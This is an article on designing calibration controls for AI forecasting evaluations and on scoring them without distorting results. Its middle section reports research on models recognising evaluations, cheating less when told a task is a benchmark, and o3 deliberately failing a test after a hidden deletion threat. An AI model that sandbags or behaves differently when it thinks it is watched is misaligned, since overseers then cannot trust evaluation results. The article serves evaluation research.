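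Published test items can reach all language models through training data, without any communication between models. The remedy in crowdsourcing is to generate new gold questions with a program, which is even easier for questions about urns and dice than for questions about images.

### Recognizing a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine leading models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

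Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results don't show how often a model would consider the question without being asked.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has looked at whether models recognise evaluations unprompted, and in December it published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In 96% of runs of one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without a matching false-alarm rate from real use, that figure doesn't show that the model can tell an evaluation from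 real use.

#### From recognition to behavior

Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models on tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

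A newer model reacted to a much vaguer hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task designed to tempt models into cheating, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They are compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because different models may react differently.

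Anthropic has also looked for such effects inside Mythos 5.2, and its audit found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. A model can recognize every test and still behave the same way in all of them, in which case evaluators could trust the results.

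A change in behavior doesn't prove intent either. Training may have rewarded careful calculation on questions that look like exams, and the model may have learned to calculate carefully only on those. Intent is more plausible when a motive appears in the model's reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 chemistry test that included a hidden note threatening high-scoring models with deletion. OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test.

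These studies concern cheating, safety decisions and deliberate failure, so they don't show that recognizing a test changes a stated probability. Recognizing a test can still help a model on main items about past events, even without any intent. Paleka, Goel and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that recognizes the question as part of a test held in 2025, with known outcomes, can deduce that the answer must be no, because she wouldn't have turned 100 until 2026. They estimate that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

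If a model notices only that it is being tested, it may answer everything more carefully. This would improve its answers to both the controls and the main items, so comparing the two would not reveal the change. The evaluator would have to compare the test with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the model can also tell which questions are controls, it can treat them differently from the forecasts around them. A bare question about an urn is easy to pick out because people rarely ask one for practical reasons.

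### Betting on one scenario

A forecaster can also answer every coin question correctly while basing all its other forecasts on a single assumed future. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a model forecasting, in September 2024, political and economic events in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election in between. A calibrated forecaster estimates each event's chance under both winners and averages the two. A forecaster that mainly wants to top the leaderboard can improve its chance of finishing first by assuming that one candidate will win.

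Suppose an election is a toss-up and there are 100 questions about whether new policies will be adopted. Each policy has an 80% chance of adoption if the first candidate wins and a 20% chance if the second wins. The correct forecast for each question is 50%.

| Forecast for every policy | Expected Brier score if the first candidate wins | Expected Brier score if the second wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
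| 50% (calibrated) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% (assumes the first wins) | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The bet is worse on average, but half the time it beats the calibrated forecast easily. If four forecasters each bet on a winner at random against one calibrated forecaster, at least one of the four will pick the right winner with probability $1-0.5^4 \approx 0.94$, so the calibrated forecaster will rarely come first.

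Some forecasters make this kind of bet on purpose. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said that he had tried to maximize his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. A model could make such a bet unintentionally if its training had left it too confident about one candidate. When evaluators compare many models with different leanings, the top model may be the one whose leaning happened to be right. Paleka, Goel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether language models made such bets, because the models' forecasts weren't very consistent.

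No coin depends on the election, so coin questions can't detect the bet. A closer control would have a program choose between two urns, with a 60% chance of one that is 80% red and a 40% chance of one that is 20% red. The chance of red on any draw is then

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56.$$

A model that assumes the more likely urn was chosen will answer 80%. But a model may average correctly over urns and still commit to one candidate when forecasting. A more direct test is to repeat the forecasting evaluation from several starting dates, so that each run depends mainly on a different uncertain event. Someone with a 50% chance of being right about each event has only a 1 in 16 chance of being right about four such events in a row.

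The controls also fail to detect copied forecasts. Many forecasting questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. A system that finds the market price and repeats it may be well calibrated on the main items and correct on every coin question without making any judgment of its own. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest giving the system the market's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it.

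### Defenses and their limits

No single precaution covers all of these routes.

| Defense | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New items for every run | Answers remembered from published items | Training on the same type of item |
| An answer key out of the model's reach | Answers copied from a file or website | Correct arithmetic without good judgment |
| Correct answers away from 50% | A habit of answering 50% | Any model that can do the calculation |
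| Matched transparent and disguised pairs | Skill or care limited to obvious controls | A change in behavior throughout the test |
| Consistency checks on related questions | Forecasts that contradict each other | Errors that fit together |

New items should differ in more than their numbers. If an evaluator publishes the urn questions and keeps another type of item private, a large drop in accuracy on the private type suggests that training has been too narrow. The private type has to be about as hard as the urn questions, so it makes sense to check this by trying both on a few older models that can't have trained on either.

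The answer key includes anything a model could use to work out the answers, such as the program that generates the items and its random seed. Panda and colleagues kept the correct answers out of their survey's code so that an agent couldn't find them by inspecting the page. An evaluator should likewise keep the key out of the model's reach if the model can open files or search the web.

#### Consistency checks for forecasters

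Consistency checks like Potash's also work on the main items. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used ten rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and gave most forecasters about 5,000 sets of related questions.

They measured a contradiction by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If $p$ is the forecast for an event and $q$ is the forecast for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

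$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

When $p$ and $q$ add up to 1, the profit is zero. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for a failed check. For 89% and 1%, the sum is also off by ten percentage points, but the profit is 0.057, because an error of the same size yields more profit near 0% or 100%.

Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 with one measure of consistency on questions from forecasting sites, and 0.49 with the guaranteed profit on questions from news articles. For some rules about conditional probability the correlation was above 0.9, while others were almost useless as predictors. The comparison covers only about a dozen forecasters, most of them based on the same few models with different prompts. Stronger models may also simply be both more consistent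 and better at forecasting. This is still more direct evidence about forecasting than anyone has for coin questions.

Some consistency rules catch simple habits that others miss. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. It fails if the evaluator also asks for the chance that two events both happen, which should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. The model answers 50% when its other answers imply 25%.

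A forecaster that bases its forecasts on one scenario may pass all of these checks. If it gives a candidate a 100% chance of winning and makes every other forecast accordingly, its forecasts are consistent. But if it gives the candidate 50% when asked directly and forecasts policies as though the candidate had already won, the contradiction is easy to find.

### A worked comparison of matched pairs

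Suppose an evaluator has 40 transparent controls and rewrites each one as a realistic case with the same numbers and correct answer. For example, the question about urns becomes one about crates of light bulbs. A model's stated probabilities are off by an average of 0.01 on the transparent controls and 0.10 on the realistic versions.

Chance can't easily explain the gap of 0.09. If the difference between the two errors in a pair has a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the average gap is

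$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.019,$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.13. Since each pair has the same numbers, harder arithmetic can't explain the gap either.

A model may do worse on the twins than on the controls because it takes care only when it recognizes a control. But the twins could also be harder, because the model has to recognize the urn problem in a longer text. Or the model may have trained on so many urn questions that it can solve those and little else.

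Two more versions of each item can help separate these explanations. One is a short, plain question in an unfamiliar format, such as one about a newly invented card game with the same chances. The other is the realistic case with an added line saying that the question tests whether the model can calculate an exact probability. The table gives the average errors to expect if only one explanation is true.

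| Version | The twins are harder | The model has trained on urn questions | The model takes more care when it recognizes a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn question | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Plain question in a new format | 0.01 | About 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Realistic case | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Realistic case with its purpose stated | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The added line should state the purpose, because Hsu and Arnesen found that only mentioning an evaluation made no significant difference. It shouldn't hint at the method, because a hint would make the question easier to solve as well as easier to recognize. Even without a hint, the line might lead a confused model to ignore background information about real factories. The evaluator can rule that out by stating in every version that the given rates are exact. The evaluator should also send each version in a separate call.

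Real results will probably fall between these patterns. If stating the purpose lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.06, difficulty or narrow training may account for the rest of the gap. Such a result would still not show whether the model had deliberately taken less care.

If a model's errors mostly match common mistakes, such as ignoring the first draw or the starting probabilities, the disguised items are probably just harder for it. Testing several other models on the same pairs also helps. A gap of about 0.09 for all of them would suggest that the items cause it, while a gap for only one would be a reason to examine that model more closely.

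All of this assumes the disguises work. An evaluator can check by mixing the 40 disguised controls with 40 main items and asking a model, in separate calls, how likely each question is to be artificial. An AUROC near 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. With 40 questions of each kind, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 0.37 and 0.63. The evaluator should try several wordings of the prompt, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that prompts chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability to recognize tests by up to 0.08.

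## Scoring the controls without distorting the overall result

Evaluators should score the controls separately from the forecasting questions. If an evaluator combines the scores on 200 forecasting questions and 50 coin questions into one average, a model's result depends on how many coin questions the evaluator included, and the worse forecaster can rank first. Scoring the controls doesn't require tossing any coins, because their probabilities are already known.

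### Comparing answers with the known probability

If a model gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads, its excess Brier score is 0.01. An evaluator who scores actual tosses will have trouble seeing this. Compared with an answer of 50%, the model's score is 0.09 better when the coin lands heads and 0.11 worse when it lands tails. The average loss is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.10. For that loss to be two standard errors from zero after $n$ tosses,

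$$\frac{0.01}{0.10/\sqrt{n}} = 2, \quad\text{so}\quad n = 400.$$

Over 50 tosses of a fair coin, a 60% forecast of heads scores better than the correct 50% forecast whenever 28 or more land heads, which happens 24% of the time. Even 400 tosses would reveal the error only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly 800.

Comparing the model's answer with 50% requires only enough repeats to average out the variation in its answers. If the answers vary with the wording of the question by a standard deviation of about five points, the average over four wordings has a standard error of 2.5 points, so an error of ten points is four standard errors.

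It is worth reporting both the average error and the average excess. A model that answers 40% to one wording and 60% to another has an average error of zero, but each answer has an excess of 0.01. In general,

$$\text{average excess} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}.$$

A large first term suggests a steady bias, while a large second term suggests inconsistency.

Economists have used the same shortcut. In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) had students watch some spins of wheels of fortune and estimate how much of each wheel was blue. One group's pay depended on a version of the Brier score and one further spin of each wheel, while the other got a flat fee. To compare the groups, Sonnemans and Offerman ignored the final spins and calculated what each estimate would earn on average, given the wheel's true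 share of blue. They found no significant overall difference.

Forecasting benchmarks sometimes also score answers against a probability, but one that is only approximately right. According to a presentation of ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark scored its prediction-market questions against the crowd's forecast until the outcome was known. This gives quick results, but it measures agreement with the crowd. If the market price is 60% and the true chance is 80%, a model that answers 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and one that copies the price gets none. This doesn't happen with a coin question, because the answer is scored against the true probability.

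#### Training on probabilities and on outcomes

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much information is lost when a model sees only outcomes. He took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of an invented event. He then trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with three kinds of reward.

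| What the reward depended on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the true probability | 75% |
| Closeness to one random outcome, 0 or 100 | About 65% |
| Using the right answer format | About 67.5% |

If a problem's answer was 40, the second kind of reward set the target to 100 with probability 40% and to 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, training on these outcomes had done no better than rewarding the format alone. The 65% is an average over several runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the result for true probabilities is about four standard deviations higher. Luck strongly affected individual runs, and in one early run the model trained on outcomes did nearly as well as the one trained on true probabilities.

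In October 2026 Levy added a note that a flaw in the training method weakens his results on outcomes. The method generates several answers to each question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division distorts forecasts when outcomes are random. With a squared-error reward, an outcome of "yes" pushes the forecast up and "no" pushes it down, and the downward push gets stronger as the forecast rises. The two pushes balance when the forecast equals the true chance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them about equally strong at every forecast, so if the true chance is 60%, upward pushes are more frequent and the forecast drifts towards 100%.

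The flaw is probably only part of the explanation. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real forecasting questions, they ended up answering 50% to every question, which he attributed to noise. In any case, the calculation for 400 tosses doesn't depend on how anyone trains a model.

### What a pooled score hides

Suppose model A has a Brier score of 0.12 on the 200 main items and model B has 0.15. The table shows how adding the 50 fair coins affects these scores.

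| Model and its answer for each coin | Main items | Coins (expected) | All 250 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, answering 50% | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.146 |
| B, answering 50% | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.170 |
| A, answering 90% | 0.120 | 0.410 | 0.178 |

If both models answer the coins perfectly, both scores get worse and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 0.030 to 0.024. If A answers 90% for heads, B gets the better overall score, although A is still the better forecaster on the main items.

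The winner depends on the number of coins. Over 200 main items, A gains a lead of $200 \times 0.03 = 6$ points of squared error, and each coin reduces that lead by 0.16 on average. A would therefore be expected to win with up to 37 coins and lose with 38 or more. If the evaluator scores actual tosses, the result also depends on luck. In the example with 50 coins, A still wins if at least 28 land heads.

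A's answers to the coin questions are a serious fault, and anyone thinking of using A should know about it. But a reader can't tell from a combined average of 0.178 whether A forecasts badly or has trouble with coins.

#### Calibration error

Pooling can make a badly calibrated model look better. Suppose the model's expected calibration error is 0.10 on the main items, and it answers 50% for every coin. If exactly half the coins land heads and no main items share their bin, the pooled error is

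$$\frac{200 \times 0.10 + 50 \times 0}{250} = 0.08.$$

In practice, the share of heads in 50 tosses differs from one half by 5.6 percentage points on average. That adds about 0.011 to the calibration error, for a total of about 0.09. With 800 coins, half of them landing heads, the calibration error would be 0.02.

When the coins share a bin with main items, they can also hide where the model goes wrong. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to each of 50 main events, and 70% of them happen.

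| Items given 50% | Number | Share that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main items | 50 | 70% | 20 points |
| Coins | 50 | 50% | 0 points |
| Together | 100 | 60% | 10 points |

A calibration chart of the pooled answers would show half the true gap. Expected calibration error partly makes up for this because the smaller gap counts for twice as many answers, but the miscalibration part of the Brier score doesn't, because it squares the gap. On the main items alone, this bin contributes 0.010 to the miscalibration part. In the pooled set, it would contribute 0.008 if the coins had their own bin, but it contributes only 0.004 when they share this one.

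Wrong answers on the controls can hide even more miscalibration. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to each of 50 main events, of which 45 happen, and to heads on each of 50 fair coin flips, of which 25 land heads. Since 70 of the 100 events happen, the pooled bin looks perfectly calibrated, although the model's probabilities are 20 points too low for the main events and 20 points too high for the coins.

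#### Discrimination

Pooling the controls with the main items can lower AUROC, the chance that an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't. Suppose AUROC is 0.85 on the main items and half of the main events happened. Of the events that happened, 80% had forecasts above 50%, and of those that didn't, 80% had forecasts below 50%. The controls are 50 coin flips, of which 25 land heads, and the model gives each a 50% chance of heads.

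| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two main items | 10,000 | 85% |
| A main item and a coin | 5,000 | 80% |
| Two coins | 625 | 50% (all ties) |

The average over all 15,625 pairs is 0.82. The model's AUROC has dropped three points even though it made no mistakes on the coins, because nobody can rank the results of fair tosses.

Pooling can also raise AUROC. Suppose only 30% of the main events happen, and a model assigns each a probability of 30%. Its AUROC on the main items is 0.5 because it ranks them all equally. Adding the 50 coins at 50% raises it to 0.57, because the model ranks the coins above the main events, and coins land heads more often than the main events happen.

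Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe a related problem in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. Splitting a Brier score into calibration and discrimination requires a base rate, which is easy to interpret for rainy days but not for a mixture of elections, epidemics and share prices. The base rate also depends on which outcome of each question the evaluator labels as the event. An item about a bag with 30 red balls and 70 blue ones could ask about either color, and the choice changes the base rate of the whole set. Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging the results over the possible labelings, but for controls it is simpler to leave them out of the calculation.

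### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

#### Separate reporting

The simplest remedy is to calculate the main score from the main items alone and list the controls below it.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on 200 main items | 0.120 | 0.150 |
| Average excess on 50 coins | 0.160 | 0.000 |
| Average error on 50 coins | +40 points | 0 points |

Both facts about A are now visible, and the number of coins no longer affects its main score. A longer report would give each type of control its own row.

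ForecastBench shows how much an overall score can leave out. Half its questions come from prediction markets, and the other half are generated from databases of share prices, conflict events and the like. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only the database questions. On market questions, an AI system had only just ranked above them for the first time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had complained in April that commentators were citing the preliminary leaderboard as proof of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in whether AI has caught up, but readers can check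 its complaint because ForecastBench publishes separate scores for the two types of question. Epoch AI's chart of the results also offers these scores, though it shows the overall score by default.

ForecastBench averages the two category scores with equal weight, however many questions each contains. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) notes that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count as much as their 521 database questions. Equal weights are defensible when both categories measure forecasting, but they would make the distortion worse if the controls were one of the categories. Model A, which answers 90% for the coins, would average 0.265, and Model B would average 0.200.

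Even with separate reporting, how much to discount A's forecasts because of its answers to the coins depends on what caused those answers. If the parser misread them, the main score may be wrong too, but if A has an odd habit with coins, the main score may be fine.

#### A pass threshold

An evaluator can instead require a model to pass the controls before its main score counts. The evaluator has to fix the threshold in advance, for the same reasons as exclusion rules in surveys, and should base it on the known probabilities. For example, the evaluator might allow an average excess of up to 0.0025, which is what a model gets if it is off by five percentage points on every item.

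This limit alone can miss a large error on a single item. A model that is off by 30 points on one of 40 items and perfect on the rest has an average excess of $0.09/40 \approx 0.0023$, so it would pass. The evaluator could catch such a model by also limiting the largest error, for example to 15 points.

A threshold keeps the controls out of the ranking, but a model with an average excess of 0.0024 passes while one with 0.0026 fails, even though the wording of a few items could easily explain the difference. Publishing the excess along with the pass or fail result lets readers see how close each model was to the threshold.

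#### Skill scores

A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference, such as someone who always gives the base rate. The usual form is

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{forecaster's Brier score}}{\text{reference's Brier score}},$$

so matching the reference gives 0 and perfect foresight gives 1. If half of all events happen, the reference scores 0.25. Model A's skill on the main items is then 0.52 and B's is 0.40. After the evaluator adds 50 coins, which both models answer correctly, the skills are 0.416 and 0.32. The gap has shrunk by a fifth again, because nobody can show any skill on a coin.

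For controls, subtracting the reference's score works better than dividing by it. If the reference is the known probability, a perfect answer has an expected score of zero on every control, whether the item is about a coin or a box of black pens. Division fails for the pens because the reference's Brier score is zero. Even with subtraction, including many zeros in the overall average would shrink the differences between models that come from the main items.

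#### Difficulty adjustment

ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from forecasters' scores. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that ordinary Brier scores were fair as long as every forecaster answered the same questions. But as new models joined and old questions closed, some forecasters got easier questions than others.

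The difficulty of a market question on the main leaderboard is the market's squared error. For database questions, a statistical model treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. The made-up scores below show how this works.

| Forecaster | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.20 | – | 0.15 |
| Y | – | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

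Y's average is 0.15 worse than X's, but on question 2, the one question both answered, Y is only 0.05 worse. The model therefore attributes 0.05 of the gap to Y and the other 0.10 to the questions, since X scored 0.10 worse on question 2 than on question 1, and Y scored 0.10 worse on question 3 than on question 2.

The comparison in this example depends entirely on question 2, so an unlucky forecast there would distort it. ForecastBench has a milder form of this problem. Bastani and colleagues say that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, so the two can be compared only through other models. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes a related approach, borrowed from educational testing, that estimates each forecaster's expertise together with the difficulty of each event.

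The adjustment seems to help when forecasters answer different questions. Dominus reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

Adjusting scores for question difficulty doesn't change the ranking when every model answers the same 250 items, because it subtracts the same total from each model. Model A, which answers 90% for the coins, still finishes behind model B. Estimating difficulty from the models' own scores can also hide a mistake they all make. If every model answers 60% for a fair coin, the question looks a little harder and the error disappears from the adjusted scores, although comparing the answers with 50% would reveal it.

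Subtracting the market's score shows what a forecaster adds to the price. On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, forecasters see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus calculated that in August 2026 someone who submitted those prices unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the leaderboard's scale, where 100 is perfect. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, and 204 of the 273 entries scored at or below 70.93.

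#### Changing the scale

That scale, the Brier Index, adds a complication. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

$$100 \times \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right),$$

so answering 50% every time gives 50. For market questions, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score before converting it. Dominus shows that this can move a published score when nobody has changed a forecast. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6. Their adjusted score was the same throughout, but newly resolved questions had raised the average difficulty by 37%.

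Mixing in controls would have a similar effect. The average difficulty of the market questions in August was about 0.077, so a forecaster who exactly matched the market would score 72.3. If a fifth of the questions were fair coins, the average difficulty would be 0.112, and the same forecaster would score 66.6.

The order of operations matters as well. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that their index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest forecasts, and then corrected this after readers objected. Converting the average of many scores keeps the ranking the same. Converting each question separately and then averaging rewards exaggeration, because for a single question the index depends on the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Take a bag in which 70 of 100 balls are red. An answer of 70% is on average

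$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

away from the outcome, while an answer of 100% is only 0.30 away. A scoring program with this mistake would prefer the wrong answer. Controls let an evaluator test for it without any model: feed the program correct and incorrect probabilities, and check that the correct ones get the best expected score.

### Correcting the main items with the controls

If a model distorts known probabilities in a regular way, evaluators might want to use the controls to correct its other answers. Economists developed this method for people, whose attitude to risk can make the probabilities they report differ from what they believe. This may have happened with the students in Danz and colleagues' urn experiment.

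Sonnemans and Offerman asked 21 students to judge whether a series of 20 tosses came from a fair coin or from a "false" one, which repeated its previous result 70% of the time. Each student's report determined a pair of payoffs, one for each kind of coin. Afterwards the students chose among the 21 pairs they would have got for reporting 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. This time a ten-sided die decided between the two payoffs, so the probabilities were known. If a student chose the pair for 70% when the known probability was 80%, the researchers took a report of 70% from that student to mean a belief of 80%.

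Nine choices, with known probabilities from 10% to 90%, gave a map from belief to report for each student. One student's choices corresponded to a report of 62.5% when the known probability was 60%, and 77.5% when it was 70%. (The half points come from averaging two versions of the same choice.) A report of 70% lies halfway between these, so the corrected belief is

$$60\% + 10\% \times \frac{70-62.5}{77.5-62.5} = 65\%.$$

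This student reported 100% for every known probability from 90% to 100%, so the researchers treated a report of 100% as the midpoint, 95%. They excluded three students whose maps went down as the known probability went up, because a single report then corresponded to several separate beliefs.

For the other 18, the correction changed little. In 79% of cases it moved the report by five points or less, and the average report went from 60.8% to 60.3%, still far from the correct average of 45.9%. The students had seen too much repetition in the tosses, and a correction based on how they reported known probabilities couldn't fix that.

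#### Reports of 50%

*A truth serum for non-bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to more general theories of how people deal with risk. The 93 participants in its experiment also reported 50% too often, a pattern that is hard to undo. According to *Lossed in translation* (Offerman and Palley, 2015), they reported 50% in 15.3% of cases, although it was the right answer in only 5%.

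Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011) point out in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* that, with the usual payoffs, reporting 50% guarantees the same reward whatever happens. A cautious person may therefore report 50% for a whole range of beliefs around it, and no correction to the reported number can recover which of those beliefs the person held. They proposed adding a fixed amount to one of the payoffs, which removes the safe option at 50%, but they didn't test this in an experiment.

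Language models can produce the same kind of flat stretch by favoring a few round numbers. If a model answers 85% when the known probability is 80%, 85% or 90%, an answer of 85% on a main item could reflect any of those three probabilities.

Making a separate map for each person is also slow. Offerman and Palley instead gave everyone the same payoff table, adjusted for a typical person's dislike of losses. Adjusting the payoffs to each individual worked no better. A language model can answer a few hundred control questions quickly, so a separate map for every combination of model and prompt is practical.

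#### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose a model answers 18% when the known probability is 10% and 82% when it is 90%, with a straight line in between. If $p$ is the known probability and $r$ the report,

$$r = 0.1 + 0.8p, \quad\text{so}\quad p = \frac{r-0.1}{0.8}.$$

Dividing each forecast's distance from 50% by 0.8 changes a forecast of 66% on a main item to 70%. It changes a forecast of 95% to 106%, which the evaluator has to cut to 100%. The division also enlarges random variation by a quarter. A model that pulled its answers more strongly towards 50% would need a larger correction, which would enlarge the variation further.

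The correction assumes that the model distorts its forecasts in the same way as the probabilities in the controls. This is most plausible when the answer format causes the distortion, for example when a ten-step scale forces the model to round. The model then converts its estimates to answers in the same way for the controls and the main items, and the correction applies to that conversion.

The assumption fails if the model handles stated probabilities perfectly but is too cautious when it has to weigh evidence. The map is then a straight line from 0% to 100%, so the correction leaves the cautious forecasts unchanged. Sonnemans and Offerman's students were in much the same position, except that their judgments were too high.

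The correction can also damage forecasts that were already calibrated. The model may treat artificial questions about urns as trick questions and shade its answers towards 50%, yet forecast real events without that bias. If events that it gives 18% happen 18% of the time, changing those forecasts to 10% raises their expected Brier score by $0.08^2 = 0.0064$.

People often prefer a gamble with known odds to one whose odds they have to guess, which economists call ambiguity aversion. An accurate map built from dice removes the effect of their attitude to known risks, but their corrected reports may still mix their beliefs with their dislike of not knowing the odds.

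An evaluator can partly check the assumption by making separate maps from transparent and disguised controls. If the maps differ, the distortion depends on the kind of question, and the evaluator has no good reason to expect either map to fit the main items. If they agree, the evaluator still has to test the correction on main items with known outcomes, preferably ones not used in deciding whether to apply it.

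That test may need a lot of events. If the correct probability is $p$ and the correction moves the forecast to it from a distance $d$ away, the improvement is two standard errors from zero after about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent events. For a fair coin and an error of ten points, this gives the 400 tosses from before. Confirming that 18% should have been 10% takes about 225 events, but confirming that 66% should have been 70% takes about 2,100. Few evaluations have that many main items, so the uncorrected score should remain the main result, with any corrected score beside it.
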